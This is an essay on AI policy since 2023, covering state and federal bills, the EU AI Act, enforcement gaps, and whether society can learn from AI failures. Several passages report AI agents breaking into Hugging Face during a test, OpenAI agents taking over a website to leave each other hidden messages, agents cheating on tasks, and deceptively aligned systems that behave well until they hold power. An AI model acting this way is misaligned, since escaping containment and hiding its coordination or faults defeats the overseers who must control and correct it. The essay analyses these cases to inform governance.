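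The United Nations has more members and even less power over developers. In August 2025 its General Assembly created an international scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue between governments. Neither can inspect a company, and both deal only with non-military AI. The panel might still give governments a shared estimate of the harm, which, judging by the second table, is as important as the size of the prize. In July 2026 China hosted a world AI conference in Shanghai, where a new World AI Cooperation Organization is based. Dodge and Hochberg see that body as Beijing's attempt to write the rules in its own favour.

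### Has rivalry weakened domestic rules?

American officials have used China as an argument against regulation. Trump cited the lead over China as his reason for calling off the May order on testing AI models. That may not have been his real reason. He had just heard from industry figures, and AI companies would have reasons to oppose costly rules even if China had no AI industry.

Britain seems a clearer case. Burnham's government wants an international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law, although Parliament is pressing for stronger oversight at home (Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026)). The government may fear being the only one to regulate, or it may have reasonably judged that a British law would reach few of the companies that matter. Meanwhile, it is going ahead with a cybersecurity bill that would make essential services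 report serious attacks within 24 hours. Attacks on British hospitals and water companies hurt people in Britain, so the government does not need to wait for other countries before acting on them.

There is plenty of evidence that states regulate despite the race. Narayanan and Kapoor count 700 AI bills in American state legislatures in 2024, dozens of which passed, and most high-risk industries have rules that apply whether or not they use AI. In June 2026, the federal government also restricted access to models from leading American companies when it feared what the models could do. Rivalry did not prevent the restrictions, but it may help explain why they lasted only a few weeks.

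This pattern fits the game fairly well. Governments regulate most readily where their own citizens would suffer, as Narayanan and Kapoor predict, and hesitate most to regulate development, where they think the prize is large. A better test of the optimists' view would be a rule that slowed a country's own frontier developers for months while foreign rivals kept going. Neither the United States nor China had adopted such a rule by early December 2026.

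## Whether AI policymaking has kept pace since 2023

Governments have written many AI rules since 2023, even though rivalry has made them reluctant to slow their own developers. The case for optimism about governance depends on such rules arriving in time, because a well-designed law does little good if companies have already replaced the kind of AI it governs.

### Why rules fall behind technology

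Technology tends to change faster than the rules that govern it, which is known as the pacing problem. One cause is that lawmaking is slow by design. A bill usually has to pass two chambers, then an agency writes detailed rules and asks for comments, and companies get time to comply. Each step gives someone a chance to catch a mistake but takes months.

Legislators also face a problem that David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, described in 1980. People can easily change a technology's course early on, but they don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, firms and customers depend on it, and changing it is expensive. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on California's AI law, describes a similar "evidence dilemma" for AI. Acting too early could entrench rules that don't work, while waiting could leave society exposed to serious risks.

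Lobbying can slow things further. A growing industry can afford more lobbyists every year, whereas its future victims usually don't know who they are.

The faster AI progresses, the more outdated a rule becomes during any given delay. If a rule takes three years to write and a dangerous capability doubles every year, then by the time the rule takes effect, the capability is eight times what the drafters had in mind. If the capability doubles every six months instead, it is 64 times as great, and lawmakers would have to finish in 18 months to keep the growth to eight times.

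### A test of timeliness

A fair test of AI policymaking is how soon a binding rule follows a serious public warning, whether the rule addresses the danger in the warning, and whether anyone enforces it.

The regulation of earlier industries sets a low standard for speed. Congress began looking into steamboat boilers in 1824 but didn't pass an effective law until 1852, 28 years later. Lucy Deane reported on asbestos dust in Britain in 1898, and the country introduced its first dust controls 33 years later, in 1931.

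For frontier AI, a reasonable starting date is 30 May 2023, when the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic joined hundreds of researchers in signing a one-sentence statement that the risk of extinction from AI deserved the same priority as pandemics and nuclear war. After that, no legislator could reasonably claim to be unaware of the concern. Starting from Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* would add nine years to every figure below, but few legislators had reason to act on a philosopher's book about systems nobody could build.

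### Voluntary commitments and summits

The first response was a set of eight commitments that seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made to the White House in July 2023. Among other things, they promised to test models for dangerous abilities before release, protect unreleased weights from theft and help people recognise AI-generated content. Nine more companies joined later.

Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies that made the commitments on what they had publicly disclosed. The companies averaged just over half of the available points, and OpenAI scored highest, with 83%. The average for protecting model weights was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. A company that protects its weights well but doesn't disclose how would also score zero, so these figures measure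 disclosure as much as conduct, though outsiders need that disclosure to hold companies to their commitments.

In November 2023, Britain hosted the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed that the most capable models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. Britain also set up an institute to test such models. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks defining which risks would be intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy any model whose risks they couldn't keep below those thresholds. Four more companies joined later. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, counted 12 companies with published safety policies in March 2025, a month after the deadline for publishing them.

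By the February 2025 summit in Paris, governments were losing interest in safety. The French hosts called it the AI Action Summit and gave much more attention to investment. The United States and Britain refused to sign its declaration, and Vice President JD Vance told delegates that hand-wringing about safety wouldn't win the AI future. The three summits produced useful institutions but no binding rules.

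### An executive order that lasted 15 months

President Joe Biden issued the quickest binding rule on 30 October 2023, five months after the extinction statement. His executive order used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to require companies to tell the government when they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and to share their safety test results. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule to create a permanent reporting system but never finalized it. Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

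Biden could issue his executive order on AI quickly because he didn't need Congress, which also meant Trump could revoke it quickly. A successor could just as easily cancel Trump's own order of June 2026, which invites developers to submit models for testing.

### California's veto and the laws that followed

California's legislature tried to impose much stricter duties in 2024 with SB 1047, which would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. According to a California State Assembly analysis, developers would have had to write safety and security protocols before training began, build in a way to shut the model down, assess its risks, adopt reasonable safeguards and undergo outside audits. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He objected that it singled out large models whether or not people used them for anything dangerous, and said smaller ones might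 prove just as harmful.

Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which drew on the history of other industries and on computer modelling, outlined the approach that the legislature then took in SB 53. The state would let companies design their own safety practices, but make them disclose those practices and give officials ways to check. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, a legislator proposed the bill on 7 January 2025 and it became law on 29 September, less than nine months later.

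New York's legislature passed its RAISE Act in June 2025. The original text would have barred companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to replace that ban with duties much closer to California's. Illinois passed a similar law in 2026. The two older state laws and the European Union's rules for general-purpose models compare as follows:

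| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | AI Act (European Union) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue and a model above 10²⁶ training operations | Much the same companies | Anyone offering a general-purpose model in the EU, with extra duties above about 10²⁵ operations |
| What they must do | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model, and assess catastrophic risks | Publish a safety framework | Document the model and its training data. Above the threshold, also test it, reduce serious risks and keep it secure |
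| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if the threat is imminent | 72 hours | Without undue delay |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Duties begin | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 2 August 2025, with fines from 2 August 2026 |

SB 53 passed quickly partly because it required so little. Winshell (2025) reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that the bill had lost safety and liability provisions after the technology industry lobbied against them. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds the same pattern across the states, where the strictest bills failed and those that became law mostly followed what companies were already doing. A legislature can therefore pass a law sooner by making it address less of the risk.

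Supporters think it is right to start with disclosure. American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that AI changes too fast for detailed rules, and that mandatory transparency holds developers to their own commitments. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* objects that this is a leisurely plan for anyone who expects powerful AI within a year or two, as Amodei does, because the state would gather evidence before starting the slow work of writing a stronger law. This is a good objection to Amodei and others with short timelines, but someone who expects gradual progress can support the same law without contradiction.

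### SB 53 and the first escapes

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face was the first public test of SB 53, and the law didn't apply. This was partly because the statute counts loss of control over a model as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and nobody was hurt. In *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, Pho (2026) reported that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both California bills, called the gap a mistake.

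Another escape stayed secret for longer. In May 2026 a group of OpenAI agents took over a German website and used it to leave each other messages. The public learned of this on 4 September, when Reuters reported that OpenAI officials had known for weeks (Irwin, 2026, *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount*). If a law had required companies to report every such escape within 15 days, California would have had weeks of extra warning before the Hugging Face attack, provided that OpenAI had noticed the May escape promptly.

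OpenAI itself asked for a tougher law in August, although it had opposed SB 53 before the bill passed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The request may be sincere, but it also fits the two-firm game, in which a firm that has just suffered from rushing is better off if the same rule binds its rivals.

There has been little visible enforcement. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking California's SB 53 by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI disputed this. The state had apparently not fined anyone under the law by early December.

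A fine might not have changed much anyway. A company with $20 billion in yearly revenue takes in the $1 million maximum roughly every 26 minutes, so it would gladly pay that to launch a day earlier. The EU's maximum of 3% of yearly revenue, about 11 days' worth, is a much stronger deterrent.

### The AI Act from proposal to enforcement

The European Commission's *AI Act* page describes the Act as the first legal framework on AI anywhere. The Commission's original proposal, from April 2021, sorted AI by use. Some uses, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour, would be illegal. High-risk uses, such as choosing job applicants or marking exams, would need documentation, human oversight and accurate data. The draft had no rules for general-purpose models, because few people outside the industry had used one. ChatGPT came out 19 months later, and negotiators spent much of 2023 adding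 rules for these models.

The EU's AI Act took effect in August 2024, but its duties applied in stages. The Commission could not enforce the duties for general-purpose models until 2 August 2026 (Euronews, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, 2026), more than five years after the Act was proposed.

The Commission's new powers are stronger than anything in American law. It can now evaluate models, restrict access to the European market, and impose fines, according to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. A company willing to ignore a fine would probably still comply to avoid losing access to the whole EU market. But the unit that evaluates models has only 36 staff, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.

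The AI Office, which uses these powers on the Commission's behalf, sent companies its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). That took three weeks, which is fast for a new regulator. But in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, 高 (2026) quotes Brando Benifei, who steered the Act through the European Parliament, complaining that the EU had learned about the Hugging Face break-in from a company's blog post.

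The EU has postponed most of its rules on particular uses of AI from August 2026 to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI inside products that already have their own safety rules. Yicai reports that by March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 national governments had told the Commission which office would be their contact point for supervising the market.

Narayanan and Kapoor want regulators to concentrate on how hospitals, employers and banks use AI. Europe has done roughly the opposite, enforcing its rules on models first and delaying its rules on uses. The Act's rules on models also apply mainly to those that companies put on the market. Its preamble largely excludes models used only for internal processes, which AI 2027's contributors would most want covered. SB 53 handles these better because it requires large developers to assess the catastrophic risks of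 using their models internally and send the state regular summaries.

### Washington's fight with the states

While states were passing AI laws, Congress debated whether to block them. In May 2025 the House passed a bill that included a ten-year moratorium on enforcing most state AI rules. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from its version. Many senators did not want to block state laws when Congress had nothing to replace them.

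Supporters of preemption, meaning a federal law that overrides state ones, tried again within months. That attempt, which Transformer's *Preemption isn’t looking any better second time round* covered in November 2025, also failed. In December, Trump told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. In March 2026, a White House framework proposed that states could keep their general laws on fraud and child protection but should not regulate AI development, which it called "an inherently interstate phenomenon", according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*.

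In June two members of the House, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, released a draft that would have preempted state laws for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The draft did contain rules for frontier models, which Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes as its most important part for many developers. The FRONTIER Act, which followed in July, would require risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, with heavier duties for larger developers. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that one of the act's aims is to set uniform national standards and so avoid a patchwork of state rules.

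The Hugging Face break-in became public that same month, and by November the politics had changed. On 19 November, Trahan outlined a revised FRONTIER Act without Obernolte's formal support. The new version sets a federal minimum and adds recursive self-improvement as a category of catastrophic risk, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Two stronger bills followed within two weeks. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) notes that all three bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and that none would override stronger state laws.

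The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require companies to get a licence before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act deals more directly with recursive self-improvement than any earlier bill. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before they are used, even internally. It would also let the government limit how fast a company's models improve and require meaningful human oversight of its research.

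The bill's weakness is its timetable, because officials could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, but most of the other measures would wait 18 months. All three bills will also lapse and have to be reintroduced if Congress does not pass them by 3 January 2027. By early December the federal government had still not enacted a law on frontier safety, and the accord that six companies signed in September remained voluntary.

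### California's November proposals

Newsom has partly reversed himself since the veto. In September 2026 he ordered state agencies to draft new safety plans, including a way to shut down dangerous models. Kuang (2026) points out in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* that the order revived parts of the bill Newsom had vetoed two years earlier. Newsom also signed SB 813 after all, which gives the state a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems.

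The resulting recommendations came out on 18 November. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state rather than companies would write baseline standards, and independent testers would check models during training, development and deployment. Companies would need a tested plan for shutting down their models. The state could cap recursive self-improvement and, in an emergency, order an immediate shutdown, which LAist's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) called a kill switch.

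These powers would cover most of what SB 53 missed, but they are still recommendations. Newsom leaves office in January, and his elected successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to start working on them with the legislature then. If California repeated the pace of SB 53, the new law would pass in the autumn of 2027 and take effect at the start of 2028. Legislators can shorten this timeline by declaring the bill urgent, which requires a two-thirds vote.

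A shutdown order would also work only on computers that California could reach. A developer with data centres in Texas might obey to keep its business in California, but a thief with a copy of the model wouldn't.

### How far AI moved in the meantime

One rough way to measure the gap is to count model generations between April 2021, when the Commission proposed the AI Act, and August 2026, when it could enforce the rules on models:

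| Developer | Newest model in April 2021 | Whole-number generations released by 2 August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-3 | Two: GPT-4 and GPT-5 |
| Google | None in the Gemini series | Three: Gemini 1 to 3 |
| Anthropic | None | Five: Claude 1 to 5 |

Companies choose these numbers partly for marketing, and the count leaves out some of the biggest changes. OpenAI's first reasoning model, which worked through a problem at length before answering, came out in 2024 under a different name. Even so, the Act's drafters were writing before most people could use a chatbot, and by the time its enforcers started work, AI agents were breaking into other companies' computers. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra a month after enforcement began.

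Progress may also be speeding up. On 5 November 2026 METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, for which Anthropic gave it access to internal data. METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speedup probably came from AI helping with the research. *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (Kornbluh, 2026) cites this finding as a reason to design quicker forms of oversight.

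The estimate covers one company and only tasks with clear goals, so it doesn't show that AI is getting better at messy work at the same rate. Outsiders also can't check it properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it might help other developers speed up. This makes it harder for policymaking to keep pace, because lawmakers can't see the best evidence that they need to hurry.

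Five days later, the AI Futures Project shortened its forecasts in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. All the contributors now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless governments or companies deliberately slow down. Previously, the contributor with the shortest timeline had given a 50% chance of this happening before 2029. They now give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

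Legislators shouldn't treat this as a second, independent warning, because the group relied mainly on an estimate that AI was already speeding up one company's research. Its forecasts are also volatile; it pushed its dates back in 2025, then brought them forward in 2026. Still, if Congress passed the SAFE AI Act in March 2027, most of its measures wouldn't start until September 2028, which should alarm even someone who gives the forecast only a one-in-four chance of being right.

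### Existing law and state bills

Optimists reasonably reply that counting new AI statutes misses most of the law that applies to AI. A bank that discriminates against borrowers breaks the same law whether a clerk or a model makes the decision. In December 2023 the Federal Trade Commission relied on a 1914 statute to ban the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition for security for five years, after the chain's system had wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters.

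Enforcement took longer than that suggests, since Rite Aid had used the system from 2012 to 2020. Old laws also cover AI's uses far better than its development. Computer-crime statutes apply to a break-in, but no law from 1914 specifies how a company must contain an agent during a test. Courts might eventually set such rules through liability cases.

The other evidence of activity is the large number of state bills that Narayanan and Kapoor point to. In 2025 every state considered AI legislation, and 38 adopted about 100 measures, according to the National Conference of State Legislatures. Legislators are not ignoring AI, but most of these measures deal with subjects such as faked images, chatbots for children or the government's own use of AI. Only three states have passed broad safety laws for frontier developers. The count shows that legislatures respond quickly to harms their voters can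 already see.

### An emergency statute

Hashim and his colleagues at Transformer disagree with people who have given up on legislation because powerful AI may arrive within months. They argue that Congress can move fast when it wants to and that the states may move faster.

The Aviation and Transportation Security Act is a fair test because it regulated an industry instead of just spending money. It became law on 19 November 2001, 69 days after the 11 September attacks. Until then, airlines had hired private companies to screen passengers. The Act gave the job to a new federal agency, the Transportation Security Administration, which had a year to take over at every commercial airport. The agency hired roughly 50,000 people and met the deadline. A national system was working 14 months after the attacks, sooner than most people would have predicted.

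Before the attacks, airlines had strong reason to hire the cheapest screeners, and congressional investigators found that screener turnover averaged 126% a year at 19 large airports in the late 1990s. In 1996 Congress ordered the Federal Aviation Administration to start certifying the screening companies, but the agency still had not issued the final rule when the attacks happened five years later. With the same Congress and industry, the delay was more than five years after a warning and 69 days after the attacks.

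The rushed law also solved less than it seemed to. In 2015, undercover government testers got banned items past the federal screeners in 67 of 70 attempts, according to press reports. Stronger cockpit doors, which the Act also required, may have done more than the screeners to prevent a similar attack.

The example suggests that the optimists are right that legislators could act on AI in weeks, but that they would do so after many people had died, and the resulting agency would need another year to start work. At the pace METR estimates, AI would progress as much in 14 months as it used to in more than two years. Hashim and his colleagues hope that fear will be enough to make legislators act without a disaster. The response to the Hugging Face break-in provides some mixed evidence on this. In September, Irwin found Congress preoccupied with other things. By December, members had written three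 serious bills, but none had passed.

### Judging the record

AI policymakers have acted faster than their predecessors. The EU's duties for general-purpose models began to apply 26 months after the extinction statement, and SB 53 began to apply after 31 months. Steamboat passengers and asbestos workers waited decades for regulation.

But boilers and asbestos hardly changed while legislators argued about them, so late rules still fitted. AI keeps changing while its rules are being written. The AI Act needed major additions before it passed, and SB 53 missed the first serious escape, which happened seven months after the law took effect. Most of the rules in force require companies to describe their safety practices. The one regulator with a statutory power to pull models from the market has little authority over what developers do with a model in-house, where the acceleration METR describes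 is happening.

Enforcement is the weakest part of AI policymaking. Companies appear to have kept about half of their 2023 promises. Biden's executive order was revoked before officials could build a system to carry it out, and California is not known to have imposed any penalties. The EU's AI Office has had its enforcement powers for only four months, so it is too early to call it a failure.

A governance optimist who cares mainly about AI in hospitals, hiring and banks can regard this record as slow but tolerable, because existing laws cover much of that use and adoption is gradual. The record is much harder to defend for frontier development, where the strongest measures after three and a half years of warnings are still bills in Congress and recommendations in California.

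## Whether society can learn from AI failures before they become catastrophic

The steamboat law of 1852, the drug laws of 1938 and 1962, and the airport security law of 2001 all followed disasters. The journalist Derek Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, lists regulation after disaster among the normal features of a new technology. Industries such as meatpacking and coal mining went through "safety chaos" before regulators caught up. The American aviation law of 1926, which the industry supported, is an exception. Society can learn from AI failures in the same way only if it survives the early ones, people find out about them, and they resemble the worse ones that could come later.

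### Surviving the early failures

Suppose an AI system can fail in a minor way or a catastrophic way, and both kinds of failure have the same cause and happen at random. If minor failures are ten times as common, the next failure has a 10 in 11 chance of being minor. The chance that the next ten are all minor is 10/11 multiplied by itself ten times, or 39%. The table shows how likely society is to get the warnings it needs before the first catastrophe:

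| Minor failures per catastrophe | If it needs one warning | If it needs three | If it needs ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99% | 97% | 91% |
| 10 | 91% | 75% | 39% |
| 1 | 50% | 13% | 0.1% |

Even in the middle row, legislators have good odds of acting before a catastrophe if they respond to a single frightening incident, but not if they need ten. The table doesn't apply to steamboats, because no boiler explosion could have stopped Congress from trying again to regulate them.

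AI failures so far have been survivable. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor mention Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, which behaved erratically in long conversations. Its developers evidently hadn't expected anyone to talk to it for more than a few turns. Google apparently never tested its Gemini image generator on historical figures. Neither product was used for anything important, so neither did much damage. The Hugging Face break-in was more serious, but nobody was hurt.

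This record can't show how many minor failures there are for each catastrophe, because there hasn't been a catastrophe yet. The AI Futures Project wants to be ready for a world in which people get "exactly one chance" to handle the biggest danger.

### Finding out about them

Society can't learn from failures it doesn't hear about. For example, the public didn't learn for months that OpenAI's agents had taken over a German website. If companies conceal nine in ten minor failures, the chance of getting ten warnings in time drops from 91% (the top row of the table) to 39% (the middle row).

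Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, relies on news reports, so it leaves out failures that journalists missed or didn't consider newsworthy. They want more research on how criminals actually use AI, mandatory reporting of failures, and protection for whistleblowers.

Narayanan and Kapoor worry more about gradual harms, such as discrimination, job losses and the decline of the free press, than about a sudden catastrophe. The researcher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes decisive disasters, such as an AI takeover, from accumulative ones, in which many smaller harms weaken society until it breaks down. Narayanan and Kapoor's concern is closer to the accumulative kind, though they doubt that it threatens human existence. Society can survive many of these harms, but they are hard to see, and legislators respond slowly to such harms, as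 they did with lead and asbestos. The dangers that Narayanan and Kapoor rank highest are therefore among those that laws prompted by disasters handle worst, which strengthens their case for early monitoring.

### Whether small failures resemble large ones

Narayanan and Kapoor expect useful warnings mainly because organisations don't give an untried system an important job. They imagine someone telling a robot to get paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. A robot that took this too literally might break traffic laws or steal, and its owner would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone let it make consequential decisions. If a system has to prove reliable in small tasks before it gets larger ones, the adoption process screens out systems that misunderstand instructions.

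The AI Futures Project offers Grok as a counterexample, saying it would not have expected a website as influential as X to tell a chatbot to avoid political correctness and then release it without checking whether it would take the instruction too literally. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly answer that X was able to withdraw Grok within hours because the chatbot wasn't running anything important. But the episode suggests that a company in a hurry may skip trying a system on small tasks first and release it untested to millions of people at once.

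Deceptive alignment is harder to answer. A deceptively aligned system behaves well during tests and early use, then misbehaves once it has enough power. Suppose developers build 100 systems, of which 80 are reliable, 15 are careless and 5 would misbehave only when the stakes were high. Small tasks expose the 15 careless systems, and removing them raises the share of reliable systems from 80% to 94%. But the five deceptive systems pass, and they will cause every remaining failure.

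Narayanan and Kapoor call deception "a mere engineering problem, albeit an important one". They argue that developers can examine a system's internals, that better AI also makes deception easier to detect, and that existing safeguards such as financial controls limit what any one system can do. The AI Futures Project thinks such defences work better against ordinary criminals than against a very capable adversary. It gives the example of the CIA, which no doubt has excellent computer security but still has to worry that some of its employees are Russian spies.

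For now, AI agents are giving developers plenty of the warnings that Narayanan and Kapoor expect. They cheat on trivial tasks, and one broke into Hugging Face during a test. But models are getting better at recognising tests, and a system would need that skill to hide its faults until they could do serious harm.

### Speculative risks and probability estimates

Narayanan and Kapoor describe catastrophic misalignment as a speculative risk, meaning that nobody knows whether the true risk is zero and that further research could settle the question. For example, in early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was either on course to hit or it wasn't, and better measurements soon ruled out a collision. By contrast, Narayanan and Kapoor think more observation would not remove much of the doubt behind a 10% chance of nuclear war in the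 next decade, because that doubt is mostly about events that haven't happened yet.

Narayanan and Kapoor also reject probability estimates of AI catastrophe as a basis for policy. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car accident from past accidents, and a poker player can calculate the odds from the rules. Forecasters of AI catastrophe have neither a set of similar events nor a precise model, so their figures are personal judgements, which often differ by a factor of ten or more. Nobody can reliably estimate the effects of a restriction either, or even be sure that it would make a catastrophe less likely. They therefore want policies that remain helpful, or at least harmless, if the assumptions behind them prove wrong.

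The AI Futures Project replies that estimates of nuclear war are subjective too. On the forecasting site Metaculus, a quarter of the estimates for a nuclear war before 2050 were below 16% and a quarter were above 40%. The group also notes that Narayanan and Kapoor worry about AI eroding social trust, although nobody has a precise model of that. These are good points, and they suggest that speculative risks differ from other risks in degree.

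The asteroid is also an odd example of a risk to set aside, because a 2% chance of impact was enough to make astronomers around the world study it more closely. They had seven years to do so before it could hit. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to fund the equivalent research on AI, but nobody knows how much time researchers have to finish it.

The AI Futures Project uses the coronavirus as an example. On 3 March 2020, the economist Tyler Cowen described two ways of thinking about it. Some people extrapolated from its rapid growth in Wuhan, while others reasoned that the world seldom changes that fast and that the worst forecasts were probably wrong. Relying on past frequencies is usually sensible, but it failed badly in this case. One correct alarm does little to show that other alarms are correct, and the group itself mentions the unfounded panic over Halley's Comet in 1910. It argues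 that deep uncertainty about a danger is no reason to act as though the danger were zero.

A simple calculation supports that argument. Suppose a government can't tell whether the chance of a $1 trillion accident is 1% or zero. Spending $1 billion to prevent it is worthwhile if there is more than a 10% chance that the higher figure is right, so the government can be very unsure and still have good reason to pay. But this holds only if the precaution works, and Narayanan and Kapoor think that many restrictions on AI could make matters worse.

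### Resilience and nonproliferation

Nonproliferation limits how many actors can obtain a dangerous capability, for example through export controls, licences for developers or a ban on downloadable models. One way to build resilience, the alternative that Narayanan and Kapoor prefer, is to make powerful AI widely available, so that defenders have it as well as attackers. They recognise that this could backfire if AI became superintelligent:

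| | AI remains a normal technology | AI becomes superintelligent and hard to control |
|---|---|---|
| Resilience through wide access to AI | Helps: more defenders can find and fix weaknesses, and no single company or model is indispensable | Could hurt: more people could release a system that nobody can control |
| Nonproliferation | Hurts: a few companies gain power, and their customers share the same weaknesses | Could help: governments have only a few developers to watch |

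In the 2000s, self-copying programs called worms spread widely because so many computers ran Microsoft Windows and shared its weaknesses. Similarly, if most hospitals and banks relied on one of a few licensed models, an attacker who found a flaw in one model could exploit every hospital and bank that used it.

The AI Futures Project doubts that wide access to AI makes a government better able to respond to shocks. It suggests that officials trying to cut off a terrorist group's money would rather deal with a few large banks than with thousands of cryptocurrencies. It also argues that regulating large companies, or making treaties between states, could reduce both the concentration of power and the risk of losing control. It adds that giving defenders AI doesn't help if that AI is misaligned too.

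The conflict is real for downloadable models, since nobody can recall one after its release. It is much smaller for rules that apply only to the few leading developers, such as mandatory testing before internal use.

Many measures would help in both futures. Narayanan and Kapoor's list includes incident reporting, whistleblower protection, legal protection for safety researchers, early warning systems and more technical expertise in government. A hospital that can treat patients while its computers are down is safer from attacks by both criminals and escaped AI agents. The AI Futures Project supports several of the same policies and calls Narayanan and Kapoor "maybe 75% allies".

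### The exchange with Derek Thompson

Thompson admires Narayanan and Kapoor's original essay and thinks it fits much of the economic evidence, such as average American growth and unemployment under 5% in May 2026. But he also considers what would follow if AI began to improve itself. Cars changed the world, he writes, but they "did not transform themselves into fighter jets and coronaviruses". Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thinks there is a 60% chance that AI will begin to improve itself by 2028.

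Kapoor and Narayanan answered Thompson in a second Knight First Amendment Institute essay. By their account, he thinks AI is abnormal because it develops dangerous abilities that even its makers didn't foresee. They quote him as saying he could understand a plan to treat AI as abnormal, under which the government would stop companies from selling products it thought too dangerous. They take this as support for extraordinary measures, though they find him vague about which ones.

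The Commerce Department's restriction of two Anthropic models in June 2026 arguably met all three of Kapoor and Narayanan's criteria for an extraordinary measure. It was precautionary, since officials acted on what the models might do. It burdened Anthropic and its customers rather than any attacker, and it bypassed Congress, which a licensing law would not. The second criterion, that a measure burdens parties only indirectly responsible for the harm, fits misuse better than loss of control. A developer is only indirectly responsible when a criminal misuses its model, but it is more directly responsible when an agent escapes during a test the developer ran.

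Kapoor and Narayanan ask people who want such measures to say where they would stop. Would they ban downloadable models, require approval for every release, or restrict where researchers can travel? They recall that after the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to distribute any bomb-making instructions online. The version that passed applied only to people who knowingly helped someone commit a crime.

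This is a fair demand, but Kapoor and Narayanan's own plan has a serious weakness. Resilience requires more of a government than a ban does, because somebody has to help the schools, hospitals and power companies that can't defend themselves. Their plan therefore depends on normal policymaking, which they concede the United States does poorly.

Kapoor and Narayanan reply that restrictions would gain only a few months, because models that anyone can download soon catch up with the best ones. Governments will therefore need resilience anyway. This argument is convincing up to a point, but a few months can be very useful to people repairing software. Kapoor and Narayanan accept this when they say that testing models before release could give defenders time to prepare.

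### The PHP flaws of October 2026

A test of resilience came on 21 October 2026, when the maintainers of PHP, a free programming language that runs about 70% of websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws, together known as PHP2Shell. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) explains that one flaw appeared when a request used up PHP's memory allowance at the wrong moment. PHP could then leave half-finished data behind and later treat it as valid, which let an attacker run code on the server without logging in.

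A PHP developer had found the first signs of this problem in 2024. The security team suspected that it might be exploitable but could not find a way to exploit it, and every proposed fix had drawbacks, such as breaking other people's software. The team made decisions by consensus and couldn't agree, so the work stalled repeatedly. The Foundation calls the delay "a structural failure". In Narayanan and Kapoor's terms, this was a speculative risk, since nobody knew whether an attack was possible. The lack of a known attack was one reason the maintainers put off fixing the problem.

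On 11 August 2026 the security firm Calif, which used AI in its work, reported a way to take over servers. OpenAI independently reported the same underlying problem that day. Research had settled whether the danger was real, as Narayanan and Kapoor would hope, but it had confirmed the danger.

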